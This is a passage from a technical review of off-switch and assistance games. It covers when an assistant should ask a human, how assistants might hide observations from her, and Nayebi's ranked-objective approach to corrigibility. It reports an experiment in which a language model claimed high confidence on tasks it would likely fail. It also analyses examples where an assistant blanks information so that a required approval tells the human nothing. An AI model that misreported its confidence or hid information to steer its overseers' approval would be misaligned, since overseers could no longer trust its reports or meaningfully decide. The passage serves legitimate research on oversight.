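where the sum runs over the outcomes o, O_ω(o) is the probability of each outcome and R_θ(o) is its value to her. With a broken shelf, this comes to 0.7 × (−1000) + 0.2 × (−700) = −840. With a sound one, it is 0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430.

The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposal is hazardous, so she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 on average and trusts the robot. Suppose that, like the assistant-unaware human, she infers nothing from a request, so she would still trust the robot if it asked. Each request reduces the payoff by 100, so asking about a hazardous retrieval would increase the loss from 840 to 940. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and it carries out a retrieval that it knows is hazardous.

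### The two thresholds

Let q be the operator's probability that the proposal is hazardous. If she goes only by this, she stops trusting the robot when the retrieval is no longer worthwhile on average, which happens when

430 × (1 − q) = 840 × q

The solution is q* = 430/1270, or about 0.34. Her actual estimate of 0.30 is just below it.

The robot, for its part, doesn't know what the operator wants. In Tong's example, she has the values in the table with probability b = 0.5. Otherwise, the retrieval is worth zero or more to her even if the shelf is broken. An operator who doesn't mind a toppled stack is hard to imagine, but the example would work equally well with a less dramatic harm.

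Now suppose the players have agreed that the robot will ask only when it has found a hazard. A request is then a credible ask, because the operator correctly takes it as evidence of a hazard, and she stops the retrieval if she minds the damage. When the robot finds a hazard, asking costs 100 for certain and saves 840 with probability b. Asking is worthwhile if 840b > 100, so the threshold is b* = 100/840, or about 0.12.

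This threshold doesn't depend on q. The robot decides whether to ask after it has seen the hazard, and the request tells the operator about it, so it no longer matters how likely she thought a hazard was. The value of q affects only how often the situation arises. Compared with never asking, a credible ask gains

q × (840b − 100) = 0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96

on average. An operator with the values in the table does much better than this, going from +49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = +271. The other sort of operator loses 30 on average, because the robot sometimes interrupts her about a hazard that she would let through.

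Overseeing is free in this example, but the general formulas allow it to have a cost too. If c_ask is the cost of asking and c_ov the cost of overseeing, they are

b* = c_ask / (840 − c_ov)

q* = (430 + c_ov) / 1270

with the robot's payoffs filled in. If overseeing cost 200, b* would rise to about 0.16 and q* to about 0.50. An operator who ignored the meaning of requests would then trust the robot even if she thought a hazard almost as likely as not.

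### Where asking would change nothing

The thresholds divide the possible situations into four. Each cell gives the robot's best choice when it has found a hazard.

| | q up to 0.34 | q above 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| **b above 0.12** | Ask, but only if the operator would read the request as a warning | Ask |
| **b below 0.12** | Act without asking | Act without asking |

Tong calls the top left cell a "slab" of avoidable harm. The robot knows that the retrieval is dangerous, and stopping it would be worth the cost of a request, but the operator would approve the retrieval anyway. Making requests free wouldn't help, because she doesn't take a request as a warning and would still approve.

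This failure affects assistants whose proposals are usually good. The better an assistant's record, the lower the operator's estimate of q, and the less likely she is to stop it when it asks. But hazards are also rarer with such an assistant, so the expected loss from the failure is smaller. With b = 0.5, it is 320q, which is 96 for the warehouse robot and 16 if hazards come up 5% of the time.

The example also depends on the robot's limited choices. In the partially observable off-switch game, an assistant that sees a hazard can switch itself off. Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask, because the proposals come from a fixed system it can't change. Suppose it could also drop the retrieval when it found a broken shelf. Half the time it would save 840, and the other half it would give up whatever the other sort of operator would have gained. If she would have gained nothing, dropping the retrieval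 earns 0.30 × 420 = 126 more on average than always going ahead, compared with 96 more for a credible ask. Dropping it is better than asking as long as her gain would have been below 200. So an assistant that can abandon its own proposals can avoid the harm even when the operator infers nothing from its requests.

### How the model relates to the original game

Tong remarks that the model becomes the original off-switch game with one round, one possible set of human values and a choice between the proposal and shutdown. This seems to give the private information to the wrong player. In the original game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat U as the human's private information and give the robot none. To recover that game, we need several possible sets of human values and only one possible state of the assistant's knowledge. Requests also have to be free, and the human has to oversee whenever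 the assistant asks.

If there were only one possible set of human values, the assistant would know everything the human knows and so would never need to ask, which is the opposite of the original result. None of Tong's theorems rely on the remark.

Overman and Bayati also derive the off-switch game as a special case in which the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the system down. This version has the same moves as the original game but lacks the assistant's uncertainty about what the human wants. As they note, their assistant asks because of the rewards it has learned about.

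### Learning from outcomes

So far, the operator's estimate of q has been fixed. If the robot makes the same kind of retrieval every day, she will see the results and may revise it. In Tong's repeated game, chance determines once, at the start, what the human values and whether the assistant's proposals are hazardous, and neither changes afterward. Shutting down stops only the current round, so the assistant keeps its later opportunities, unlike in Freedman and Gleave's example, where it lost them.

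The operator doesn't need to understand shelf brackets to learn from a toppled stack. After each outcome, she multiplies the odds of a hazard by the probability of that outcome if there is a hazard, divided by its probability if there isn't. If we take logarithms, each outcome adds to or subtracts from her log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Two quantities determine how long she takes to stop trusting the assistant:

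- **L** is the distance she has to cover, which is the log-odds at q* minus her log-odds at the start.
- **η** is the average amount by which one outcome raises her log-odds when the proposals really are hazardous. It is large if hazardous and safe proposals lead to visibly different results.

She needs at least L/η rounds on average, because her log-odds must rise by at least L in total and each round raises them by η on average. The last outcome may carry her past the threshold, so the average number of rounds is at most (L + M)/η, where M is the largest rise that a single outcome can produce.

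These limits don't apply to the warehouse robot, because a stack never topples if the shelf is sound, so a single toppled stack proves there is a hazard. The operator stops trusting the robot after one retrieval, whether or not the stack topples. Even a normal retrieval is twice as likely with a broken shelf as with a sound one, so it raises her estimate that the shelf is broken from 0.30 to 0.46, well above 0.34. But the retrieval she learns from topples the stack 70% of the time.

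Subtler harm takes longer to notice. In Tong's other example, a coding agent finds a hidden bug that its proposed change would expose, and the chief executive who supervises it can't read code. Suppose the average payoffs are again −840 and +430, users complain after 30% of harmful changes and 10% of safe ones, and she initially puts the probability of harm at 5%. Then L is about 2.27 and η about 0.154, so she takes 15 to 22 rounds on average to stop trusting the agent. At a loss of 840 per round, the expected damage by then is more than 12,000.

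The lower limit, L/η, is therefore highest when the assistant has earned a good reputation and its mistakes are hard to see. A more accurate initial estimate of q, or outcomes that are easier to interpret, would shorten the wait, but this kind of learning still requires letting the harm happen.

### Asking as a warning for next time

The assistant can also change the human's mind by asking, even if she is going to approve the current request. Tong studies an assistant that asks in every round if its proposals are hazardous and never asks if they are safe. The human answers the first request using her old estimate of the probability that the proposals are hazardous, so that action still goes ahead. By the next round, she infers that only an assistant with hazardous proposals would have asked, and raises her estimate to 1. From then on, she stops the action if she minds the harm.

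Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the players give to the next round's payoff compared with this one's. With the robot's payoffs, asking costs 100 in every round, starting now, and saves 840 with probability b in every round after the first. Compared with always going ahead, the total gain is

(840bγ − 100) / (1 − γ)

This is positive if b is above b*/γ = 100/(840γ). The threshold is higher than in the single round because the cost of the first request comes before any benefit. With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from about 0.12 to 0.13. At b = 0.5, the gain is 2,780.

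That threshold applies to one plan, which Tong describes as deliberately wasteful in one respect. After the second request, the robot knows whether the operator minds the damage, because only one who does would stop the retrieval. Yet it keeps asking an operator who doesn't mind, forever. If it stopped asking her once it knew, then with γ = 0.9 the plan would beat always going ahead for any b above about 0.03. So b*/γ isn't the point at which a warning becomes worth giving.

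The plan also assumes an unusual human who ignores what a request means when she answers it but understands it perfectly by the next round. If she understood it immediately, there would be no delay, and the assistant's request would be a credible ask, as in the one-round game. The requests would achieve nothing if she never understood them, and she would learn only from outcomes.

Tong doesn't compare asking with learning from outcomes, since the baseline is an assistant that always goes ahead without asking, even after the operator has become suspicious. We can compare the two in the examples above. The warehouse operator loses trust after one retrieval with or without a request, so asking in the first round wastes 100. Without a request, the chief executive would approve 15 or more harmful changes on average, and a request reduces that to one. An early warning is most valuable when the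 human learns little from outcomes.

The best plan for the repeated game is unknown. It would combine requests with learning from outcomes, and Tong leaves open whether it has a simple threshold like b*. The threshold results also assume that the human's values and the quality of the proposals are unrelated. That assumption would fail if, for example, cautious firms bought safer robots. In this model, nothing physical carries over from one round to the next, whereas a real stack that topples today would still block the aisle tomorrow.

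### Other repeated games with private information

In most other recent models of repeated assistance, only the human has private information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for example, studies when an assistant should ask a user to clarify a request, and only the user's goal is hidden. Such models can't produce Tong's failure, because the assistant never knows of a danger that the human can't see. But they help show how two players come to understand each other's signals.

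In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study players who start without a common language. In each round, the human learns what she currently wants and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Her action has to be useful in itself and also signal to the assistant what to do. With their learning methods, the players' long-run average payoff is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of plans would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. Repeated play therefore doesn't make an optimal pair of plans easy to find, even when only one player has private information.

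*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a small example to show that a person's ability to correct a robot can depend on whether the robot reads her actions as signals. The two take turns adding blocks to a tower, and only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. For shape A, her next block must go at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good. If the robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone, a block at the side is only twice as likely under A as under B, so a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of B will build B whatever she does. But if it assumes that she chooses her blocks partly to inform it, a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have used the top. She can then correct the robot in one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one move is enough in a whole class of such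 games.

In all these models, the players share a payoff. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) drops this assumption but keeps the assistant's private information. Its AI agent knows its chance of succeeding at each task and reports high or low confidence. The user then either does the task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pays the agent a smaller fee to try. The agent may be honest, or it may care only about its fees, which it earns whether or not it succeeds.

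Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. A user who expected honesty would attribute a failure to bad luck, so an agent that wanted the fee could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation for honesty. The user also learns nothing about tasks she does herself, so the agent can have a reason to report low confidence to avoid a visible failure.

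They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculated that this way of reporting destroys 68% of what the user and the agent could have gained from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood exactly how the model reports could recover less than a third of the loss.

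## When the assistant can affect what the human sees

In all the games so far, chance settled what the human would see before the assistant made its choice. Real assistants often have some control over this. An assistant that runs a command can switch logging on or off, and one that lists options decides which to leave out. In the software update example, an assistant able to hide the laptop's age would have done so, because the assistant-unaware human did better without knowing it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study when an assistant that shares the human's goals has reason to hide things from her.

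### Partially observable assistance games

In a partially observable assistance game, the human and the assistant can act many times. At each step, both choose an action, the state changes, and each receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the new state and both actions. They share a payoff that depends partly on preferences only the human knows. A player's plan can use everything that player has seen and done so far. No algorithm can find an optimal pair of plans for every such game in polynomial time.

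Garber and colleagues show in an appendix that the partially observable off-switch game is a one-round case.

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if the assistant has another action that

- has the same effect on the state and on the immediate payoff, and
- gives the human a strictly more informative observation, whatever she does.

As before, one observation is more informative than another if adding noise to the first produces the second. The first condition excludes cases in which the assistant has to choose between informing her and getting something done. The definition ignores what she already knows, so hiding her operating system's version from her counts as interference even if she saw it a minute ago. Emmons and colleagues regard this as a minor flaw because none of their examples depend on it.

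An assistant that shares the human's goal often has a reason to reveal bad news. In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install a program on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the program is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant switches logging on, she runs it only after a successful installation, and they earn 0.5 on average. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had earlier shown that an AI trained on feedback from people who see only part of what happens can learn to inflate its performance, but the assistant here maximizes the true payoff.

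Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human can work out everything the assistant has observed, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never interferes. They take any optimal pair and replace each interfering action with its more informative alternative. The human knows what the assistant saw, so she knows when it would have interfered and can add the missing noise herself. This leaves the payoff unchanged.

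### Hiding options to pass on information

An assistant with private information may have to interfere with what the human sees. In the main example, a human asks her computer which of ten versions of CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips, are available to install. Some of the available versions won't work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can't send her messages and can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. Installing an available, compatible version is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

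The assistant should remove every incompatible version. The human can then pick anything on the list, and they always earn 1. If the assistant shows her the full list, she has to guess. In the paper's version of the game, every combination of available and compatible versions is equally likely, except those in which nothing works, and her guess is right only about 53% of the time. Showing the full list is the only action that doesn't interfere, so every optimal pair involves interference.

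This works even if the human takes the list at face value. An assistant-unaware human ignores messages, so an assistant can't help her by describing what it knows, but it can still help by changing her options.

If the assistant can send the human enough messages to report everything it has observed, some optimal pair of policies again involves no interference. In the example, the assistant could leave the list alone and tell her which versions are compatible.

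### Interference by a whole policy

Removing versions from the list can help two players with the same goal because the assistant's choice of what to remove also carries information. If the human knows the assistant's plan, she can learn from a short list which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. But she can no longer tell whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible, so neither list is a noisy copy of the other. The machine that reported only whether two numbers matched worked in the same way, by making what the human heard depend on what the assistant had seen.

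Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which assumes that the human knows the assistant's plan. A policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, the assistant could follow a different plan that has the same effects on the state and payoff but gives the human more informative observations. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. Their theorem allows the players to influence each other's observations over time, whereas Lehrer and colleagues' theorem about information in common-interest games covers players who move once and simultaneously.

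The proof starts with the assistant plan that leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average, among those that belong to an optimal pair. A more informative plan would leave her even less uncertain. It would also belong to an optimal pair, because she could add noise to what she sees to reproduce what the chosen plan would have shown her. This contradicts the choice of plan, so no plan is more informative than the chosen one.

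The theorem doesn't guarantee that the human will find the resulting signals natural. In an example from the appendix, her thermometer shows a random number below zero if it is cold outside and a random number above zero if it is warm. The assistant has better clues and can overwrite the reading. Each overwrite is interference when taken alone, but if the assistant always displays its estimate in degrees, she is better informed than she was by the thermometer. A plan that encoded the estimate arbitrarily would be just as informative by this definition, though only to someone who knew the code.

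### Learning what a short-sighted human wants

The second reason to interfere is that the human may know something the assistant needs. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a human picks one of two machines on a computing cluster. Each machine is built for either graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or CPU machine and only slightly about the brand. The assistant watches her choose and must later pick a GPU or CPU machine for her. Her choice is worth 1 if she gets what she prefers, and the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it is right.

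The difficulty arises when both machines on offer have CPUs, one from each brand. If she sees this, she picks her favourite brand, which doesn't reveal whether she prefers GPUs. If each of her preferences is equally likely to go either way, she and the assistant earn 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. But if the assistant makes one machine look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals this more important preference. She then gets her favourite brand only half the time, so they earn an average of 0.5 now and 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

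She and the assistant could also earn 10.5 without interference if she picked the first machine whenever she preferred GPUs and the second whenever she preferred CPUs. That requires an agreed code that overrides what she wants at that moment, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. They prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies needs either such a code or interference, and this time the interference is at the policy level too. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't help, because she has the information that the assistant lacks.

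A channel from the human to the assistant does help. She can take her favourite brand and report that she prefers GPUs, and they earn 1 + 10 = 11, more than under either of the other plans. Emmons and colleagues prove that with full channels in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which she takes what she sees at face value and picks whatever is best for her at the time, and the assistant never interferes. The channel from assistant to human is meant to remove the first incentive. They acknowledge that the assistant could ask about a single decision, but they have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden.

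### Sparing an error-prone human a harder decision

The third reason applies even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error, Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff). The larger β is, the more reliably the human picks the better option, and she makes most of her mistakes when two options are close in expected payoff.

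The human has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which reveals which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, which reveals only which is better. If she sees only the summary, her expected value for the better flag is 4.

| What she reads | Gap between the flags | Chance she picks the better flag (β = 1) | Average payoff |
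|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page | 7, half the time | 99.9% | 3.86 overall |
| | 1, half the time | 73% | |
| Summary | 4 on average | 98% | 3.93 |

A human who never erred would earn 4 with either. The summary is slightly better for this human because it stops her from treating the choice as unimportant when the gap is 1. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the formal model doesn't include length, and the result comes entirely from the sizes of the gaps.

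In this example, the manual is better if β is below about 0.77, because an unreliable human gains a lot from knowing when the stakes are high. Above that, the summary is better, but by at most about 2%.

All three incentives arise between just two players. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a different reason to withhold information: an attacker may be listening. In some games, an AI can help a defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, but only if it reveals just part of what it knows.

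### Why Emmons and colleagues do not call it deception

Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the things someone considers 70% likely are true. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can always form calibrated beliefs, even if the assistant interferes with what she sees. She treats the assistant as part of the environment and applies the usual rules of probability. When a CUDA version is missing from her list, it may be unavailable and compatible, unavailable and incompatible, or available and incompatible. These three cases are equally likely, so she should give the version a one-third chance of being available.

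Interference can leave the human less certain, but it doesn't make her wrong on average, so the paper avoids the word "deception". The result also holds if the assistant changes its policy between games in a way she knows, or if she doesn't know its policy but has calibrated beliefs about it.

The assistant's policy can still work when the human knows it. In the cluster example, a human who prefers GPUs still does best to choose an apparent GPU machine, even if she knows that such machines are sometimes fake, because it may be real.

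But few users know their assistant's policy in this sense. Someone who takes the CUDA list at face value believes that every missing version is unavailable, which is false a third of the time. The mistake does her no harm in this game, but it would if she then told a colleague that a version had been withdrawn. The choice of word therefore depends on assuming that the human knows the policy, because some of the same actions would create false beliefs in a human who doesn't.

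### An experiment with five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding products has both a benefit and a drawback. Each of five products has two qualities, H and R, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth H + R to both players. The assistant sees R for some of the products and hides a fixed number of them. The human sees H for the rest and chooses one, using the Boltzmann rule on H alone. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest R, counting any R it can't see as 0.5. Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting.

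If the human always takes the visible product with the highest H, we can calculate the averages exactly:

| Products whose R the assistant sees | Hides 0 | Hides 1 | Hides 2 | Hides 3 | Hides 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.333** | 1.300 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 1.000 |
| 1 | **1.333** | 1.331 | 1.292 | 1.229 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1.333 | **1.352** | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.208 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.366 | **1.370** | 1.346 | 1.266 |
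| 4 | 1.333 | 1.377 | **1.398** | 1.389 | 1.306 |
| 5 | 1.333 | 1.383 | **1.417** | **1.417** | 1.333 |

If the assistant has no private information, hiding products only does harm. The more private information it has, the more products it should hide, as Emmons and colleagues expected and found. But even an assistant that sees every R should leave the human two or three products to choose from, because only she can see H.

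The second row understates the incentive, because the assistant has to hide the same number of products every time. If it could wait until R is below 1/3 to hide the one product it knows about, and otherwise hide nothing, it would earn 1.344, more than by always hiding nothing.

In a second set of simulations, the assistant saw R for two products, and Emmons and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01 the human chooses almost at random, and the assistant should hide four products, which in effect makes the choice for her. This yields about 1.21, compared with 1.00 if it hides nothing. As β rises and her choices become more reliable, it should hide fewer. The simulated human follows a formula that doesn't consider why a product is missing, and Emmons and colleagues leave open whether the trends hold in other games.

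### Hiding information from a human with an off switch

The positive results hold for every partially observable assistance game, including one where the assistant first decides what to show the human and then asks whether to go ahead. The reasons to interfere can also apply in such a game. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always asks earns 1, while the best pair earns 7/4 because the assistant runs legacy code without asking. Suppose its designers forbid it to run anything without approval, but it can blank the part of the screen that shows the human's version number.

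The assistant should blank the screen whenever it has legacy code. Without the version number, the human expects the proposal to be worth +½ on average, or +1 if she infers that the code is legacy, so she approves it either way. With modern code, the assistant leaves the screen alone, and she decides as before. The payoff is again 7/4, and legacy code runs on every computer, just as it did when the assistant didn't ask. The assistant has obeyed the rule, but the human's answer about legacy code no longer depends on anything she knows. If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it would have no reason to hide the version, and the payoff would be 2.

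This example shows only that hiding information can replace acting without asking. Emmons and colleagues' examples have no off switch, and the observations in Garber and colleagues' games are fixed, so neither paper determines when an assistant that could hide information or act without asking would do either. A UC Berkeley thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, puts both problems in the same framework but analyzes them separately.

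In all these games, the assistant also interferes only for the human's benefit. Emmons and colleagues expect real assistants to interfere for both good and bad reasons, and a person who sees a shortened list or a blank screen can't tell from that alone whether the reason was good or bad.

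## Giving deference its own place in the assistant's objective

In the games so far, the assistant waits only when waiting raises the payoff it shares with the human, so its deference depends on what each side knows. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this deference also weakens if the human is irrational or the AI is overconfident. It also requires an AI that already aims at what is good for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls meeting this requirement a difficult open problem and proposes a way to change any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown.

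Nayebi instead has the assistant value deference for its own sake and rank it above the task. The setting is a PO-OSG in which the assistant can also send the human a message along with its choice. The aim is to meet five conditions from Soares and colleagues' paper on corrigibility. The assistant should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not cause them to press it, make sure that any AI it creates also obeys, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi describes the result as the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already presented agents that satisfy all five conditions by a different approach, along with a case in which such an agent is still less corrigible than we would like.

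### The five terms

The assistant receives five scores, in this order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 if it waits, and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access:** minus the amount by which its move changes the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** minus the average amount by which its move changes the expected values of several other quantities, which the designer chooses.
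5. **Task:** the ordinary payoff, which is u_a if the action goes ahead and u_o if it does not.

The switch counts as working if a refusal from the human would leave the assistant off. In the 2025 preprint, Nayebi defined "off" to include every state that follows a refusal, so even a disconnected switch would have passed the test. The version published in 2026 fixes this by recording separately whether the assistant is on or off.

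The assistant can't see the whole state, so the second and fourth terms use its beliefs. Each compares what the assistant expects after its move and the human's reply with what it would have expected had it done nothing. Suppose it thinks the switch has a 95% chance of working if it does nothing and a 60% chance after its move. The second score is then −0.35. If the fourth term tracks the switch and one other quantity that stays the same, its score is −0.175.

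Both terms penalise changes in either direction, so an assistant that repaired a broken switch would lose points. This conflicts with Soares and colleagues' informal description of corrigibility, which includes a tendency to repair safety measures that break.

### What the ranking does

In a lexicographic order, a lower term counts only when all the higher ones tie, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same. When deference ranks above task payoff, no amount of payoff can make up for a worse deference score.

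Nayebi implements the order as a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, in which each weight is larger than the next. If payoffs lie between −B and B, and c is the smallest impact penalty above zero that can occur, the weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

In the File Deletion Game, B is 5. If c is ½, the weights 120, 80, 60, 40 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. An assistant that waits, lies, has the largest possible impact and earns the worst payoff still scores 120 − 60 − 40 − 5 = 15. An assistant that acts without asking but does everything else perfectly scores at most −120 + 60 + 5 = −55.

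The motivation for separate terms is a proof that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions in every environment. The proof relies on environments where the agent can permanently replace its rewards with larger ones. But a weighted sum is also a single number, so an assistant that maximised it would have the same incentive to replace its rewards. Nayebi's positive results hold because the games they cover don't include that action.

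### The single-round theorem

Theorem 1 states that with these weights, under every optimal plan, the assistant waits after every observation, leaves the switch alone, makes only true statements and incurs no impact penalty. Within those limits, the plan maximises the task payoff. To prove that the assistant always waits, Nayebi takes any plan in which it sometimes acts or switches itself off and replaces those moves with waiting. This always raises the deference score by more than the other terms could fall, so the original plan can't have been optimal.

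Nayebi stressed in a January 2026 talk that this holds whatever the human's policy is. The deference score depends only on the assistant's own move, so the human's knowledge, rationality and inferences from a request make no difference.

The theorem assumes that waiting is always possible and that some true message, perhaps silence, brings the impact penalty to zero. The second assumption is strong because the penalty also covers the effects of actions that the human approves. If an approved action would change a tracked quantity, there may be no true message that does this. The assistant would then have a reason to choose true statements that lead the human to refuse, even if the action would be good for her.

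Always deferring doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2, doing nothing is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant meets all the single-round conditions, but the pair still earns −2. A vigilant human refuses whenever the action looks worse than doing nothing. If the human is vigilant and doing nothing is worth at least 0 on average, the pair's expected payoff is never negative.

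### The File Deletion Game with ranked terms

With Nayebi's ranking, the assistant in the File Deletion Game waits for the human to decide about legacy code as well as modern code, even though it can predict that the human will make the wrong decision about legacy code. If the assistant sends no message, the expected payoff falls from 7/4 to 1.

The assistant can't drop a bad proposal either, because switching itself off scores as badly as acting. In the version of the game where legacy code does more damage, this lowers the payoff from 5/4 to 1/4.

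These losses disappear if the assistant can tell the human what it knows and she takes it in. Once the assistant is sure to wait, its message is the only choice it has left that affects the task payoff. In the File Deletion Game, it should report the type of code, since the report is true and needn't affect the tracked quantities. If the human uses the report, she and the assistant earn the ideal payoff of 2.

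In return, the assistant's deference no longer depends on who knows what. Showing the human her full version number or blurring the assistant's view of the bugs in a codebase can't make it ask less. It would also still give her a chance to refuse if its task term were wrong, for example if the task reward had the wrong sign, as in Carey's model. However, it might choose true but one-sided statements to get her approval. Nayebi relies on the impact term to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, so this protection depends on which quantities the term tracks.

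The obvious drawback is that the assistant also waits for people who shouldn't be deciding. The theorem applies to any human, so an autonomous car built this way would wait for the toddler in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example.

### Errors in the learned terms

Real systems would have to learn these scores from data, so Theorem 2 allows for errors. Call it a failure if the assistant acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or has an impact penalty. The theorem gives

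P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best weighted sum, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned version of that sum. The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure by how much the weights satisfy the three conditions. With the weights above, the margins are 70, 70 and 10.

An error of 0.01 in the deference score alone becomes 1.2 after weighting, and the formula then allows a failure probability of 62%. That figure is very pessimistic. An assistant that exactly maximised the learned sum would still always wait, because errors of 1.2 are too small to close a gap of 70.

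A more serious difficulty is that ε_model is the largest error across all possible situations. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. A system can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare situation that its training data didn't cover. The theorem gives no protection in such a situation unless we can also bound the error there.

### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to repeated games in which the assistant can also create other agents, which inherit its five terms. The assistant now maximises a discounted sum over all rounds, where γ is the weight of the next round relative to the current one. Acting without asking might bring later benefits, so the proof requires each margin to be larger than anything the assistant could gain in later rounds:

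Δ > 2γ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)/(1 − γ)

This condition is severe because it can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, while the four largest weights add up to more than 4α₄. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 in the best case, but overlooks that raising α₄ also forces the weights above it to rise. With the weights in our example, γ has to be below about 0.016. For more patient assistants, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards, but doesn't work out what margins would remain.

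The bounds themselves also weaken quickly:

- The failure bound is proportional to the error, but its multiplier grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the multiplier includes a factor of about 1.1 billion.
- A second bound concerns a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Even without failures, the formula allows a 96% chance that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds.
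- The guarantee that the human benefits requires the worst expected payoff in any round to be at least B, which is also the highest payoff possible. It therefore applies only if every round goes as well as it could and there are no errors. If doing nothing is always worth 0, a similar proof gives a more useful guarantee.

The deference term may itself cause problems over many rounds. It gives the assistant +1 each time the assistant waits and, as defined, 0 when it makes no move. A refusal that shuts the assistant down therefore ends these rewards, which would give a patient assistant a reason to seek approval.

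An assistant that applied the ranking to each round separately would avoid most of these problems, because the single-round theorem would hold in every round. Nayebi makes a similar point in replies to readers of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that an agent with lexicographic preferences will in practice consider only its first priority, because it must choose the plan more likely to defer even if the chances differ by one in a billion, whatever happens to truthfulness or the task. Nayebi answered that the safety terms test only the current step, so the assistant can satisfy the first one exactly by waiting. The reader agreed that this works mathematically but thought it would be hard to build an AI that is short-sighted in the right way.

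A reader also asked where "don't kill all the humans" belonged. Nayebi proposed adding it to the fourth term. That seemed low to the reader, since deference is pointless if no humans are left. Nayebi replied that it could go in the second term instead, but that the fourth already works as a hard constraint.

### What nobody can verify

Nayebi also proves that no program can tell, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Given any computer program, we can build an agent that breaks the rules if and only if that program eventually stops. A program that could always tell whether an agent will break the rules would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve. The result doesn't rule out checking a particular agent, or an agent with a restricted design.

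Checking a limited number of steps is easier, and Nayebi argues that a randomised test can do it efficiently without revealing private data. But the test in the preprint passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter. So it could pass an agent that breaks the rules in 10% of runs, although the result defines a safe agent as one that never breaks them.

### Ranking obedience instead of asking

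A designer could instead rank obedience first and the decision to ask lower. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a lexicographic utility with two layers, the first for the response to shutdown and the second for ordinary preferences, about which the AI is uncertain. That uncertainty gives the AI its reasons to defer on ordinary tasks, as in the original off-switch game. In the File Deletion Game, this seems to leave the assistant free to run legacy code at once, since nobody has told it to stop.

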